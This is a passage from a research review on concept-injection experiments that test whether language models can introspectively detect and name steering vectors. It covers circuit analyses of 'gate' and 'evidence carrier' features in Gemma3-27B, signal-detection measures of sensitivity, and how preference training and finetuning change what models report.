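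Qwen's other wrong answers were also typical examples of nouns. With the apples excluded, its guesses were on average more concrete (4.06 versus 3.70 on a five-point scale) and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Llama's guesses differed from the injected concepts in the same ways and were also more common words.

Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the guesses reflect the models' defaults rather than the injected content. But the judge counted near misses as correct, which weakens this argument because the remaining wrong answers were bound to look unrelated to the injected content. Still, near misses can't be common, since the rates of correct naming are low even with them included.

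The averages don't rule out a weak influence from the injected concept either. A model that combined a strong default with a weak trace of the concept would also give guesses that were too concrete on average. A better test would use a stricter judge and check whether each guess is closer in meaning to the concept injected in that trial than to one drawn at random from another trial.

### Changing the naming without changing the detection

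Lederman and Mahowald also tried to affect naming and detection separately. In one experiment, they replaced the model's prewritten "Ok." with the concept word, so that a model about to receive the bread vector appeared to have answered the researcher's explanation with "Bread."

This helped naming more than detection at every layer in both models. The largest improvements were:

| | Detection | Correct naming |
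|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 22.7% to 34.1% (layer 75) | 6.1% to 23.8% (layer 35) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.7% to 36.5% (layer 40) | 8.1% to 17.4% (layer 40) |

When the experimenters left the odd word in the conversation but injected nothing, neither model claimed to detect a thought. So the models weren't simply treating a strange reply as a sign of injection.

The experiment shows that the models can use a clue in the text to name the concept. It's weaker evidence that they detect an injection without any access to its content, because the same clue would help a model that had weakly detected the content. Llama's best improvement was also only slightly larger for naming (9.3 points) than for detection (7.8 points).

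Another experiment, on Qwen alone, stopped the injection at the end of the question. Detection hardly changed, as the previous section described. The experimenters didn't trust the lenient judge for this comparison, so they counted how often the concept word appeared in the reply. From layer 50 onwards, the word appeared significantly less often than when the injection continued, so many of the correct names at those layers evidently depended on steering during the reply.

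At layers 20 to 40, though, stopping the injection made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. These include the layers where its claims of detection hold up best under the control questions about another model. Any correct names it gave there didn't need continued injection. They could have come from traces of the injection the model stored while reading the question, but this result can't show whether the model recognised those traces.

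The last of the four lines of evidence is timing. In Qwen's replies with injections at layers 20 to 35, wrong names first appeared after about 12 words, whether they were "apple" or something else. Correct names appeared later, after about 15 words with the injection at layer 20 and 43 at layer 35. A judge that read the replies one word at a time found that the claim of detection usually became clear first, often at the first token, followed by wrong names and then correct ones.

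Lederman and Mahowald take this to mean that Qwen tends to say "apple" early unless the steering has time to push it towards another answer. That fits the delay at layer 35, where a model has written about 40 words while steered by the vector before it names the concept. By then it may also have written something that reveals the concept. Some of the delay could have a simpler cause, though. A reply that names an apple has already answered the question, so the correct names can only come from replies that didn't say "apple" early. The gap at layer 20 is only about three words.

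None of these experiments alone proves that detection is content-agnostic, but together they make it hard to argue that Qwen usually identifies the injected concept when it says yes. The evidence is weaker for Llama because Llama names injected concepts more accurately and the last two experiments didn't include it.

### Vectors without a name, and layers that favour one task

Lindsey's tests with random and reversed vectors also help to separate detection from naming. Random vectors rarely drew a yes, but reversed concept vectors at strength 4 drew one about as often as ordinary concept vectors. In both cases, the names the model gave followed no recognisable pattern. Reversing the bread vector doesn't produce a vector for an opposite of bread, so the model had no obvious right name to give.

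This suggests that a model doesn't need a nameable concept to say yes. But the low rate for random vectors shows that detection depends on more than the size of the disturbance. Detection can therefore be "content-agnostic", in the sense that it doesn't indicate what was injected, and still work better for some vectors than for others.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested 500 concepts in Gemma3-27B and found that the model detects injections most often when they are made in the middle layers. When the experimenters write the "yes" themselves and the model only has to name the concept, its accuracy keeps improving towards the late layers. Opus 4.1 likewise sometimes mentioned a concept injected in a late layer without reporting that it had detected an injection.

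Qwen3-235B shows a similar split, with detection best at layer 30 and naming best at layer 70. In Llama, detection and naming both peak at layer 30.

An intervention inside Gemma also affected the two abilities unequally. When the experimenters reset a group of internal features that favour "no" to the values they have without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Forced naming, in which the model is given the "yes" and has to name the concept, fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%.

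The separation between detecting a concept and naming it isn't complete. With injections in the middle-to-late layers, concepts that Gemma detected more often also tended to be ones it could name. The two abilities may share some mechanisms in those layers, or the vectors for those concepts may be better at both triggering a detection and producing a word.

### A concept injected earlier and recovered later

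The best evidence that the injected content remains available to the model comes from *Latent Introspection*. The researchers inject the vector only during an opening exchange and remove it before asking their question, so steering can't supply the answer directly. They inject nine concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: cats, bread, love, fear, death, truth, creativity, programming and music. They then read the probability that the model will continue "The answer is" with "yes", rather than sampling replies.

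When the model got only a plain description of the injection, its probability of answering yes was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so a few hundred sampled replies would have included almost no yeses. The researchers then added a document explaining how a transformer can retrieve information from earlier positions, along with the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of a yes rose to 39.9% with an injection, but only to 0.8% without one.

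The document also states that models can introspect, so it might just have made the model more willing to say yes. The low false positive rate is evidence against this. Meaningless Latin filler of the same length had much less effect on the model's answers to this question, as did texts about balcony gardening and the history of human introspection. Across 16 of the prompts, random vectors raised the probability of a yes by an average of only 0.24 percentage points, compared with 21.1 for concept vectors of the same length.

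It is less certain whether the model benefits from understanding the mechanism. With the same document, its accuracy was 84% when the researchers falsely told it that they had retrained its weights, and 70% when they described the intervention truthfully. (Accuracy here is the average of the rates of correct yeses and correct noes, so guessing gives 50%.) The model evidently couldn't tell which kind of intervention it had undergone.

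The model also did well without a technical explanation, reaching 68% without a document and 84% with the Latin filler when asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient". But this question is easier to answer without any knowledge of an injection, because a concept that influences the model's processing may simply be salient.

Larger models responded differently. Qwen2.5-72B reached 88.6% with the explanatory document, but other documents helped it about as much. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document raised the false positive rate to 97% and lowered accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, which is worse than guessing.

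To find out whether the model retained the content, the researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts in random order and asked for the number of the one they had injected. A leftover bias toward saying "love" wouldn't be enough, because the model would have to connect that bias with the number beside "love" on that list.

They measured success by mutual information, the amount that the model's choices reveal about the injected concept:

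I = H(choice) − H(choice | injected concept)

H is uncertainty in bits. The first term measures how varied the choices are overall, and the second measures how varied they remain once the injected concept is fixed. With nine equally common concepts, a model that always chose "programming" would be right on one trial in nine, but both terms would be zero, so its choices would carry no information about the injected concept. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits.

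The result was 0.61 bits with the plain description and 1.05 bits with the explanatory document. One bit halves the number of equally likely candidates, so 1.05 bits roughly narrows nine concepts down to four or five. The figure reached 1.66 bits with a poetic prompt about concepts "echoing" and the text on human introspection.

The averages hide large differences between concepts. These are the results for some of them with the plain description and the explanatory document:

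| Concept | Chosen when injected | Chosen on average across all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

"Programming" looks like this model's default guess, as "apple" was for another model. That would make sense for a model built for coding, and the model often chose "programming" when the researchers had injected something else. Love and fear are better evidence that the model retained the content of the injection, because it rarely chose them unless they had been injected. For bread, the model's choices showed almost no sign of the injection.

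These results also reflect the model's preferences at layer 62 of 64, not its final answers. The researchers used the logit lens there because information about the concept dropped sharply in the last two layers. Some of the content was therefore available shortly before the output, though the model might not have reported it.

### Information that persists without being recognised

Lederman and Mahowald accept that the effects of the injection persist and call this result striking, but they deny it shows that the model recognises what the researcher injected. Information can influence a choice without the model representing it as an injected thought.

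When the researchers inject "love", the model might store altered keys and values for the opening exchange. When it later reads a list in which "love" is number 4, attention could bring back the altered values and make that entry stand out, so the model would favour "4". The model would need to match the stored trace to an item on the list, but it wouldn't need to register that the trace came from an injection or was a thought of its own.

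In the revised version of *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting", meaning that the model's answers carry information about whether a concept was injected and which one it was. They acknowledge that an anomaly detector and a persisting trace, working separately, could produce both results.

They found some evidence that detecting an injection and identifying the concept go together. Across their 24 prompts, those that improved detection in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen also tended to improve the choice of concept, with a correlation of 0.68. This would make sense if both tasks relied on the same capacity. But the correlation was weak and not significant in the two larger models. The prompt that gave the most information about the concept, 1.66 bits, also left the model no better than chance at telling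 whether there had been an injection, as Lederman and Mahowald's objection would predict.

The content-agnostic view also has to allow for a model that carries plenty of information about bread or love outside the detector. On this view, the detector just doesn't use that information when it produces the yes.

### A correct yes followed by "apple"

Suppose a researcher injects the thought of bread, and the model answers yes, it detects a thought about an apple. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the typical case, in which the model correctly detects an injection but makes up its content.

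Lindsey can also accept the yes as introspective, since he allows that a model may detect an injection and still invent the name.

Someone who thinks the injection only made the model less sure of its "no" will regard the whole reply as fabricated. On this view, the model had to name something after saying yes, and "apple" was the easiest word to produce. Both this explanation and Lederman and Mahowald's predict a wrong name, so the error doesn't count against either.

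The findings in *Latent Introspection* raise the further possibility that a model that answers "apple" may have retained the injected concept but failed to report it. This is more plausible for a concept such as love, which the researchers could partly recover, than for bread.

A follow-up question could help separate these accounts. Suppose the researcher injects "bread" and the model says "apple". The researcher could then show it a shuffled list containing "bread" and ask either which concept it thinks was injected or which one it would most like to write about. If the model chose "bread" no more often than chance on either question, the content would probably be unavailable to it. If it favoured "bread" equally on both, a lingering trace of the injection would explain the choice without any recognition. Only a much stronger preference for "bread" on the question about the injection would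 suggest that the model had connected the concept with the injection.

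## How the yes-or-no decision is computed inside the model

After a vector for bread is injected at layer 37, Gemma3-27B has 24 layers left to produce a "yes" or a "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces this computation by changing parts of those layers and measuring how the answer changes. The researchers found that the injection activates a very large number of internal features, which together switch off a much smaller group that otherwise makes the model say no.

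### Changing one feature at a time

The feedforward part of a layer, the MLP, takes in one long vector and outputs another. The individual numbers in these vectors rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the MLP using parts called features, which are easier to interpret. Each active feature adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by the feature's activation. Gemma Scope 2, a set of transcoders from Google DeepMind, has about 262,000 features for each layer of Gemma3-27B.

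Researchers can guess what a feature responds to by looking at the texts that activate it most. To find out whether the model's yes-or-no answer depends on the feature, they have to change only that feature. Macar and colleagues did this in two ways, using the same prompt with and without an injection.

**Ablation** here means running the model with an injection but resetting the feature to the value it has without one. If the model then detects fewer injections, detection depended on how the feature responded to them. **Patching** means running the model without an injection but giving the feature the value it would have with one. If the model then claims an injected thought, the feature's response can produce the claim by itself.

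In both cases, the experimenters add a correction to the MLP's output:

Δ = (T − F)d

Here F is the feature's current activation, T is the target value and d is the feature's fixed vector. If a feature falls from 20 to 5 when a thought is injected, ablating it adds 15d. The experimenters make these corrections at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

### Features that make the model say no

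To find features with a direct influence on the answer, the researchers gave each one a score:

score = a × d · (u_yes − u_no)

The feature's activation is a, and u_yes and u_no are the vectors the model uses to compute its logits for "yes" and "no". A feature with a negative score pushes the model towards "no". The researchers took the 200 features with the most negative scores and called them gates. Most are in layers 45 to 61.

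The gate with the strongest push is in layer 45. In text that has nothing to do with injected thoughts, it responds to words just before or within an emphatic no, such as "a resounding NO", and to ordinary questions with negative answers, such as whether wheel covers will scratch a car's wheels.

This gate is most active when there is no injection. Its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenters inject the original vector or the same vector with its sign reversed, so a plot of activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V.

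A single feature can't produce this shape from the injected vector alone. In simplified form, a feature computes

a = max(0, w · x + b)

where x is the incoming vector, and w and b are fixed. An injection changes x from h to h + αv, so

w · x + b = (w · h + b) + α(w · v)

This is a straight line in α, so the feature's activity can rise or fall as α increases, but it can't rise and then fall. A peak at zero therefore needs at least two other features, one that responds to positive strengths and one to negative strengths. Suppose the first has an activation of 2α when α is positive, the second has an activation of −2α when α is negative, and each subtracts its activation from a gate that starts at 10. The gate then falls to 4 at both α = 3 and α = −3. This would explain why injecting either A − B or B − A can trigger a detection.

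Rescaling is unlikely to be the main cause of the inverted V, though it could produce a similar shape. Gemma rescales the residual stream vector before each MLP, so a large injection in either direction shrinks everything else in the vector, including whatever keeps the gate active. But the base version of Gemma, from before post-training, also rescales its vectors, and its inverted V is much weaker.

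### Features that carry the evidence

The researchers looked for the missing inputs among features that become more active as the injection gets stronger and that suppress the top gates. They also required each feature's activity to correlate with detection and with naming the concept. About 441,000 features qualified, roughly 7% of the transcoder features after the injection layer. They are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection. The researchers call them evidence carriers because each seems to respond to disturbance along its own direction and to add a little evidence that something has changed.

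Some carriers match the injected concept. For example, one that responds to geological terms activates for "granite", and one that responds to astronomy activates for "constellations". Others are more general, such as a feature for interjections and informal phrases that activates for bread, trees and monuments.

To check that the carriers suppress the gates, the researchers reset the carriers that feed the top gate while injecting six concepts at strength 4. The gate's activity roughly doubled, from 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Resetting features with only weak links to the gate made little difference.

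A separate method gave a similar picture. It measures how much of the injection's effect on the answer passes through each feature:

importance = (1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂s) ds

A is the feature's activation, s is the injection strength, L is a measure of the answer (such as the score for "yes" minus the score for "no") and ΔL is the total change in L. The integral runs from zero to the full injection strength. A feature scores highly only if the injection changes its activation and that change affects the answer. For bread, the main path ran from food-related and more general features at layer 37, through the evidence carriers, to the same gate in layer 45.

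### Which parts the answer depends on

The researchers tested each part of the circuit by resetting it on injection trials and by patching it into trials without an injection.

| Part changed | Detection rate when reset | Detection rate when patched into clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 45 | Falls from 39.0% to 24.2% | Rises significantly |
| The gates (up to 200 features) | Falls from 39.5% to 10.1% | Up to 25.1% |
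| 441,000 evidence carriers | Falls from 38.6% to 13.8% | About 10.5% |
| The 200 features that most promote "yes" | No meaningful change | Close to zero |
| All attention in any one layer | Little change | No significant rise |

Resetting the gates removes about three quarters of detections, more than resetting the entire layer 45 MLP does, because the gates are spread over many later layers. No other single MLP or attention layer has as large an effect as the layer 45 MLP, and none of the others significantly raises detection when patched into a clean run.

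In Gemma, the "yes" appears mainly because the injection takes away the usual "no". The features promoting "yes" don't matter, but the answer can still change to "yes" because lowering the score for "no" by 6 affects the choice just as much as raising the score for "yes" by 6.

When the experimenters patched the gates to low values without adding a concept vector, the model claimed an injected thought up to a quarter of the time. The gates therefore affect the claim, but this rate is well below 39.5%, so they can't account for every detection. Patching in the carriers has even less effect, although they are supposed to control the gates. The transcoder only approximates the MLP, and some of the signal may travel through parts of the computation it doesn't capture, or through attention.

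The role of attention is the least clear part of the circuit. For the 50 attention heads that seemed to influence the answer most, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the residual stream whether the model would detect a concept. Adding a head's output to the stream changed the classifiers' accuracy by an average of only −0.1 percentage points. No single head seems essential, but several could carry the same information and so make up for the loss of any one. Attention in layers 39 and 61 does account for some of the injection's effect, as measured by the importance scores.

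### Why trees are detected and monuments are not

Gemma's average detection rate was about 38%, but the rate varied widely by concept. It detected an injection of "trees" on 97% of trials and "monuments" on none. Of the 500 concepts, it detected 55 at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. Vivid, concrete concepts such as garlic and thunderstorms had high detection rates, but the 63 it never detected included silk, pillows and mirrors.

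The same circuit operates for trees and monuments. The carriers suppress the top gate, and resetting the carriers lets the gate recover. The researchers suggest that for concepts like monuments, the carriers don't suppress the gate enough, so the model still answers "no".

That is plausible, but the evidence from the top gate is weak. The correlation between its activity and a concept's detection rate is −0.228, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation. A regression on 4,500 features from the later layers explained 62% of the variation, compared with 44% for a regression on the concept vectors themselves. Whether the model detects a concept therefore seems to depend on the combined response of many features, of which the top gate is only one.

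An injected concept can affect a reply even when the model doesn't detect the injection. With "irony" injected, Gemma answered that it detected nothing, then wrote that the exercise made it feel like "a character in a philosophical joke". This resembles Claude's remark about the calm ocean. The circuit may explain such replies, since the concept can influence the wording through other routes while the gates stay active enough to produce a "no".

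### A similar division of labour in smaller models

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* looked for a circuit in three smaller models without using transcoders. Its task resembles Godet's localization test but also lets the model say that nothing happened. The prompt lists ten labelled words, and the researchers add a concept vector to one of them or to none. The model must give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers read its choice from the scores for the first output token, so they don't need a second model to judge the reply.

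They found two groups of attention heads. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of all the heads in each model, affects whether the model names any position. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it names. Resetting and patching the gate heads had large effects:

| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "none" despite an injection | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
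| The same, with gate heads reset | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |
| Names a position without an injection | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| The same, with gate heads patched | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |

The researchers also combined gate outputs from an injection at one word with router outputs from an injection at another. The models named the router's word on 38% to 40% of trials and the gate's word on only 3% to 5%. When the researchers reset the gate heads but left the location in the router heads, the models answered "none" on 54% to 76% of trials. A model could therefore answer "none" even when it had information about where the injection was.

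This supports the general idea that an injection has to overcome a default negative answer, but it doesn't replicate the circuit in Gemma3-27B. The parts are different, which may be due to the different tasks. In the position task, the vector is added at one earlier word, so only attention can bring information about it to the place where the model chooses its answer. In Gemma3-27B, the injection normally continues to the end of the prompt, so an MLP there can respond to it directly. The position study didn't examine how MLPs process the signal.

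It did find a possible reason why models detect some concepts and miss others. Concepts that the models located well changed the keys that the gate heads read only slightly more than poorly located concepts did (1.08 to 1.22 times as much), but the heads' queries picked up these changes 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. The model's ability to read a change mattered more than the change's size. This fits the finding in Gemma3-27B that longer concept vectors aren't easier to detect.

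Injecting random vectors of matching length didn't make any of the three models name positions more often than no injection did. The study takes this as evidence against a detector that responds to any large disturbance. But it used the 300 concepts that each model located best, so it compared random vectors with unusually detectable concept vectors. Even so, the result counts against the idea that evidence carriers cover every possible direction of disturbance, at least if smaller models have something like these carriers.

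### A yes that doesn't depend on the text

The circuit in Gemma3-27B is evidence against the view that the model makes up its yes after the fact. The researchers removed most of the detections by changing fewer than 200 features before the reply began. The signal travels from the injected vector through the carriers and gates to the answer, without passing through any written text.

Some of Gemma's replies fit this argument less well. With "chocolate" injected, one began "Oh... oh wow. Okay. Yes." By the time the model wrote "Yes", its own exclamation was already in its context. Since some evidence carriers respond to interjections, the injection might first have produced the "oh wow", which then made a yes more likely. The model's internal state would still have determined whether it opened with an exclamation or a "No", but the yes would have come partly from the text. The position task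 avoids this problem because it scores only the first output token.

The circuit is less useful against Godet's objection that an injection weakens any firm "no", because it shows how that could happen. The top gate responds to negative answers about wheel covers as well as thoughts, so an injection that switches it off might weaken "no" as an answer to almost anything. Macar and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with a general bias towards yes. The results do show that the effect depends on particular features and varies greatly between concepts. But the gate experiments use the question about injected thoughts, so they can't show that the effect is specific to that question. A direct test would inject the same vectors while asking whether 1+1=3, and measure whether the gates' activity falls as far and whether resetting them restores as much confidence in "no". Lederman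 and Mahowald's logit lens readings suggest that the effect is more specific in two larger models, but nobody has linked those readings to gates like Gemma's.

One experiment offers a hint about whether anything in the circuit represents the model's state as a thought. The researchers took the average difference between detected and undetected concept vectors at layer 37 and added it to the model's activations during ordinary prompts. The model's replies became more assertive and enthusiastic, but no more surprised. When the researchers instead used the corresponding difference at layer 45, after the model had processed the injection for several layers, the replies also became markedly more surprised. The layers in between seem to add a signal of novelty that the concept vectors lack.

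A signal like this comes closer to representing "this is out of place" than a vector for bread does. But another model scored surprise from the style of the replies, so a feature that produces exclamations could raise the score without representing anything about the model's own state. Even a real novelty signal might be responding to something odd in the conversation, such as an unexpected word in the prompt, rather than to the model's own state. Singh and colleagues grant that detection can be accurate and ask whether it involves more than sensitivity to irregularity.

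In the position study, information about the injection's location isn't enough to produce a report while the gate heads are reset. The study interprets this as indirect evidence of metacognitive representation in those heads. This result rules out the simplest mechanism, in which the model translates the disturbance directly into a position label. But a component could suppress a positive answer until it received enough evidence, without representing what that evidence was about.

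A commenter on the researchers' online summary of the Gemma work suggested that such machinery may not be specific to introspection. The commenter had found an attention head in Qwen3-8B that is normally inactive but helps trigger a refusal when a request is harmful. Gemma's gates, by contrast, are active by default, and an injection switches them off. In both cases, a small group of components controls whether the model departs from its usual answer. The comparison is speculative, but if it is right, a model could report an injection using general machinery for overriding a default, with no part devoted to monitoring itself.

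Researchers have traced the carriers and gates in detail only in Gemma3-27B, largely because few open models come with transcoders. No comparable account exists for Claude Opus 4.1, whose replies started the dispute. Concept injection is also highly artificial, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. The carriers and gates may respond to natural states, such as uncertainty or a conflict between two plans, or they may respond only when a researcher disturbs the model.

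## How training changes what the model reports

Post-training largely creates the gates that hold back a yes in Gemma3-27B. In the experiments in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the base model, which has had only pretraining, reported detecting a thought on 39.5% to 41.7% of injection trials, about as often as the post-trained model. It also did so on 42.3% of control trials, where the post-trained model never did. The injection trials alone would therefore show almost no effect of post-training.

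According to the prompt, injections occur on half the trials. A base model continues documents, and someone writing such a transcript without knowing which trials had injections might well write "yes" a little under half the time. So a yes rate can reflect an ability to tell the trials apart, a tendency to answer "yes" regardless of the trial, or both.

### Sensitivity and response threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, separates a subject's sensitivity from their threshold for saying yes. It assumes that each trial gives the subject internal evidence, which varies even when there is nothing to detect. The subject says yes when the evidence exceeds the threshold. Sensitivity is how far a real signal shifts the evidence, relative to its ordinary spread. Lowering the threshold produces more hits (correct yeses) and more false positives, while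 greater sensitivity can produce more hits without more false positives.

The standard measure of sensitivity is d′, pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false positive rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1, so a model with 84% hits and 16% false positives has a d′ of about 2. A model with 50% hits and 2.3% false positives also has a d′ of about 2, so it is equally sensitive but has a stricter threshold.

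For base Gemma, taking the hit rate as 40%:

d′ = z(40%) − z(42.3%) ≈ −0.25 − (−0.19) = −0.06

The base model's d′ is about zero, so its answers carry almost no information about whether there was an injection. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) also uses d′, because a model that always claims a change gets every injection trial right but still has a d′ of zero.

The formula gives no finite d′ for the post-trained model, because its observed false positive rate is 0% and z(0%) is minus infinity. If its true false positive rate were 1%, its 38% hit rate would give a d′ of about 2. At that sensitivity, the base model's lax threshold would have given a hit rate of about 97%. Post-training therefore seems to have raised both sensitivity and the threshold, and their effects on the hit rate roughly cancel out.

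A single d′ is a rough summary here. The formula assumes that an injection shifts the evidence without changing its spread, but Gemma detects trees almost every time and never detects monuments.

### The stage at which the ability appears

OLMo-3.1-32B is useful for finding out when this happens because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Pretraining came first, then supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies. The next stage was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. Reinforcement learning came last.

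Macar and colleagues tested each copy on Lindsey's 50 concepts. The model had a high false positive rate after both pretraining and supervised finetuning, and after supervised finetuning it answered yes less often with an injection than without one. DPO was the first stage after which the model detected some injections with a false positive rate of about zero.

DPO and supervised finetuning differ in what they reward. In supervised finetuning, the model only has to make the example reply more likely. DPO minimises this loss for each pair:

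loss = −log σ(β(Δ_preferred − Δ_rejected))

Each Δ is the change in a reply's log probability since this training began, β is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Making both replies more likely by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged. The loss falls only if the preferred reply's Δ rises relative to the rejected reply's, so training can lower it by making the rejected reply less likely.

To find out which part of this matters, the researchers took the model as it was after supervised finetuning and trained it in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, in percentage points.

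| Training | Detection minus false positives |
|---|---|
| None (the supervised copy) | −11.5 |
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO without comparison to the starting model | +12.8 |
| A different loss that also contrasts the replies | +14.3 |
| Imitating the preferred replies only | −13.5 |
| Imitating the rejected replies only | −16.2 |
| DPO with shuffled labels | +0.6 |
| DPO with reversed labels | −21.8 |

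Every method that trained the model to favor the preferred reply over the rejected one worked. Training it to imitate replies didn't, even when they were the preferred ones. Using the same text and loss but swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels at random in half the pairs had an effect indistinguishable from zero. Reversing every label left the model worse than before training. The model therefore has to learn a consistent preference for the better reply, not just see the pairs.

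The subject of the replies matters much less. When any one category of data, such as code, safety or science, was left out, the difference was still 8 to 14 points. Training on a single category gave a difference ranging from 3.8 points for safety to 14.9 for multilingual data. The ability evidently doesn't depend on examples about thoughts or inner states.

Macar and colleagues did not identify the mechanism by which contrast helps, so the following explanation is a guess. Rejected replies are often fluent and on topic, so training against them may teach the model to hold back answers that sound plausible. Imitation training includes no plausible answers to avoid. "Yes, I detect an injected thought" sounds plausible on every trial, and a model that has learned to hold back such answers might give it only when something besides plausibility favours it.

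The negative numbers in the table suggest a less flattering explanation. A model that says yes 22 points less often with an injection is responding to it, but in the wrong direction. Part of this may come from the scoring, which counts garbled replies as non-detections. But Sridharan found that an injection tends to weaken whichever answer a model already favours. A model that often says yes on control trials would then say yes less often with an injection, and a model that always says no could only move towards yes. On this view, preference training made the model strongly favour "no", and the higher d′ reflects the injection weakening that default.

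The circuit in Gemma fits both explanations, because the gates make "no" the default answer and the injection removes that default. Resetting or patching any one component in base Gemma has no meaningful effect on its answers, so post-training did build something. Whether it built a detector depends on how specific the injection's effect is to questions about injected thoughts, and the training experiments didn't include control questions that could show this.

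DPO alone also doesn't explain how well Gemma does. When the researchers applied it to base Gemma, the largest difference they got was 4.6 points, compared with 38.2 for Google's post-trained model. They think Google's recipe includes stages or data they couldn't reproduce.

### Signals behind a "no"

If the threshold is high, a model may answer "no" even when it has some evidence of an injection. Lederman and Mahowald looked for this evidence with the logit lens in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and included only trials where the model coherently answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as in control trials. The late layers then brought it back down.

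Even an increase of that size can leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the odds of a yes are 1 to 3,000 without an injection. A tenfold increase makes them 1 to 300, and the model still almost always says no. A thousandfold increase makes them 1 to 3, so the model says yes on a quarter of trials if no later layer undoes the change.

The ratio didn't rise on ordinary questions, so this isn't just a general lean towards yes. Lederman and Mahowald describe the later fall as suppression and conclude that detection is more robust than the models' answers suggest. But the late layers could also be correcting a mistaken lean, and we can't tell which from the readings. The large effect of the explanatory document in *Latent Introspection* is easier to understand if the signal is there and how readily the model reports it varies.

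Ferrara found a wider gap between what a model's activations contain and what it reports. He altered the computations of eight open models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and asked them whether anything had changed. None did better than chance. Yet in the two models whose intervention strength he had calibrated, a linear probe trained on labelled activations detected the intervention with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. By itself, this is unsurprising because the intervention changes the activations, and it doesn't show that the models use that difference.

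One of Ferrara's models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial he could score, but tended to state lower confidence when he had intervened. Given one trial with an intervention and one without, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the intervention about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This could be weak detection. Godet's explanation also predicts it, since he thinks a disturbance makes a model less sure of its answers.

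Some of the reluctance to say yes seems to be a learned habit of denying inner states. A model with this habit will answer "As a language model, I don't have thoughts" whatever has happened inside it. Macar and colleagues trained five models on about 1,000 preference pairs in which the preferred reply affirmed having internal states and the rejected reply denied it. At a moderate injection strength, four of the five then detected more injections. All five did when the preferred reply claimed more cautiously that something in the model plays the same role as a feeling. False positives stayed near zero in both cases.

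Training the models to sound emotional raised detections but also produced many false positives. Training them to hedge had no effect. So the improvement came from the models no longer denying internal states, rather than from a more expressive style. It also required contrastive training, since supervised finetuning on the same data often produced models that claimed to detect an injected thought whether or not there was one.

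At half the usual injection strength, weakening Gemma's general tendency to refuse raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The new rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.8. The original d′ was about 1.85 if the true false positive rate was 0.1%, which could easily show up as zero in a test. In that case, a lower threshold for reporting an injected thought could account for the entire rise in detections.

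### Training the report directly

Researchers can also train a model on the detection task itself. In the simplest version, Macar and colleagues learned one vector and added it to the output of a single layer of Gemma on every trial. They trained the vector on 400 concepts. The target response was a one-sentence yes naming the concept on injection trials and a one-sentence no on control trials. On 100 other concepts, the vector raised the detection rate by 74.7 percentage points, so the model had previously detected at most about a quarter of those injections. The joint rate rose by 54.7 points, and there were still no false positives.

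This is strong evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. The learned vector is the same on every trial, so it contains no information about whether a concept was injected or which one. The model's ability to tell the trials apart must therefore come from its existing weights. The vector also helped when the researchers injected concepts at layers after the one where they added the vector. They conclude that it mainly brings out an existing ability by making the model more assertive. The logit lens supports this, since it shows that the vector includes a general push towards "YES".

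With the vector in place, the main gate becomes less active and the features that matter most lie in the last few layers, so the vector isn't simply amplifying the circuit that the untrained model uses. A constant vector can change how later layers process their input, so the same weights may perform a somewhat different computation.

The vector does not improve Gemma's self-knowledge in general, either. The researchers tested whether the model could tell its own replies from replies someone else had written for it. Without the vector, it denied writing 36.3% of the other person's replies and 5.6% of its own. With the vector, it denied writing 16.1% and 3.1%. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, so the model became worse at telling the replies apart as well as less likely to deny writing a reply. Its written reasoning also became shorter and less likely to mention hints that had changed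 its answers.

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) finetuned seven open models on 500 concepts, mixing the detection examples with ordinary instructions. They injected each vector only at the last token of the prompt, so continued steering couldn't supply the concept's name during the reply. The table shows results for three of the models on 121 concepts absent from the training data.

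| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Correct naming after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0% | 90.8% | 78.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the seven models gave a false positive on clean trials after training. The naming results contrast sharply with those of Lederman and Mahowald, whose untrained models mostly guessed. Models can report the content of an injection, at least once they have learned to use it.

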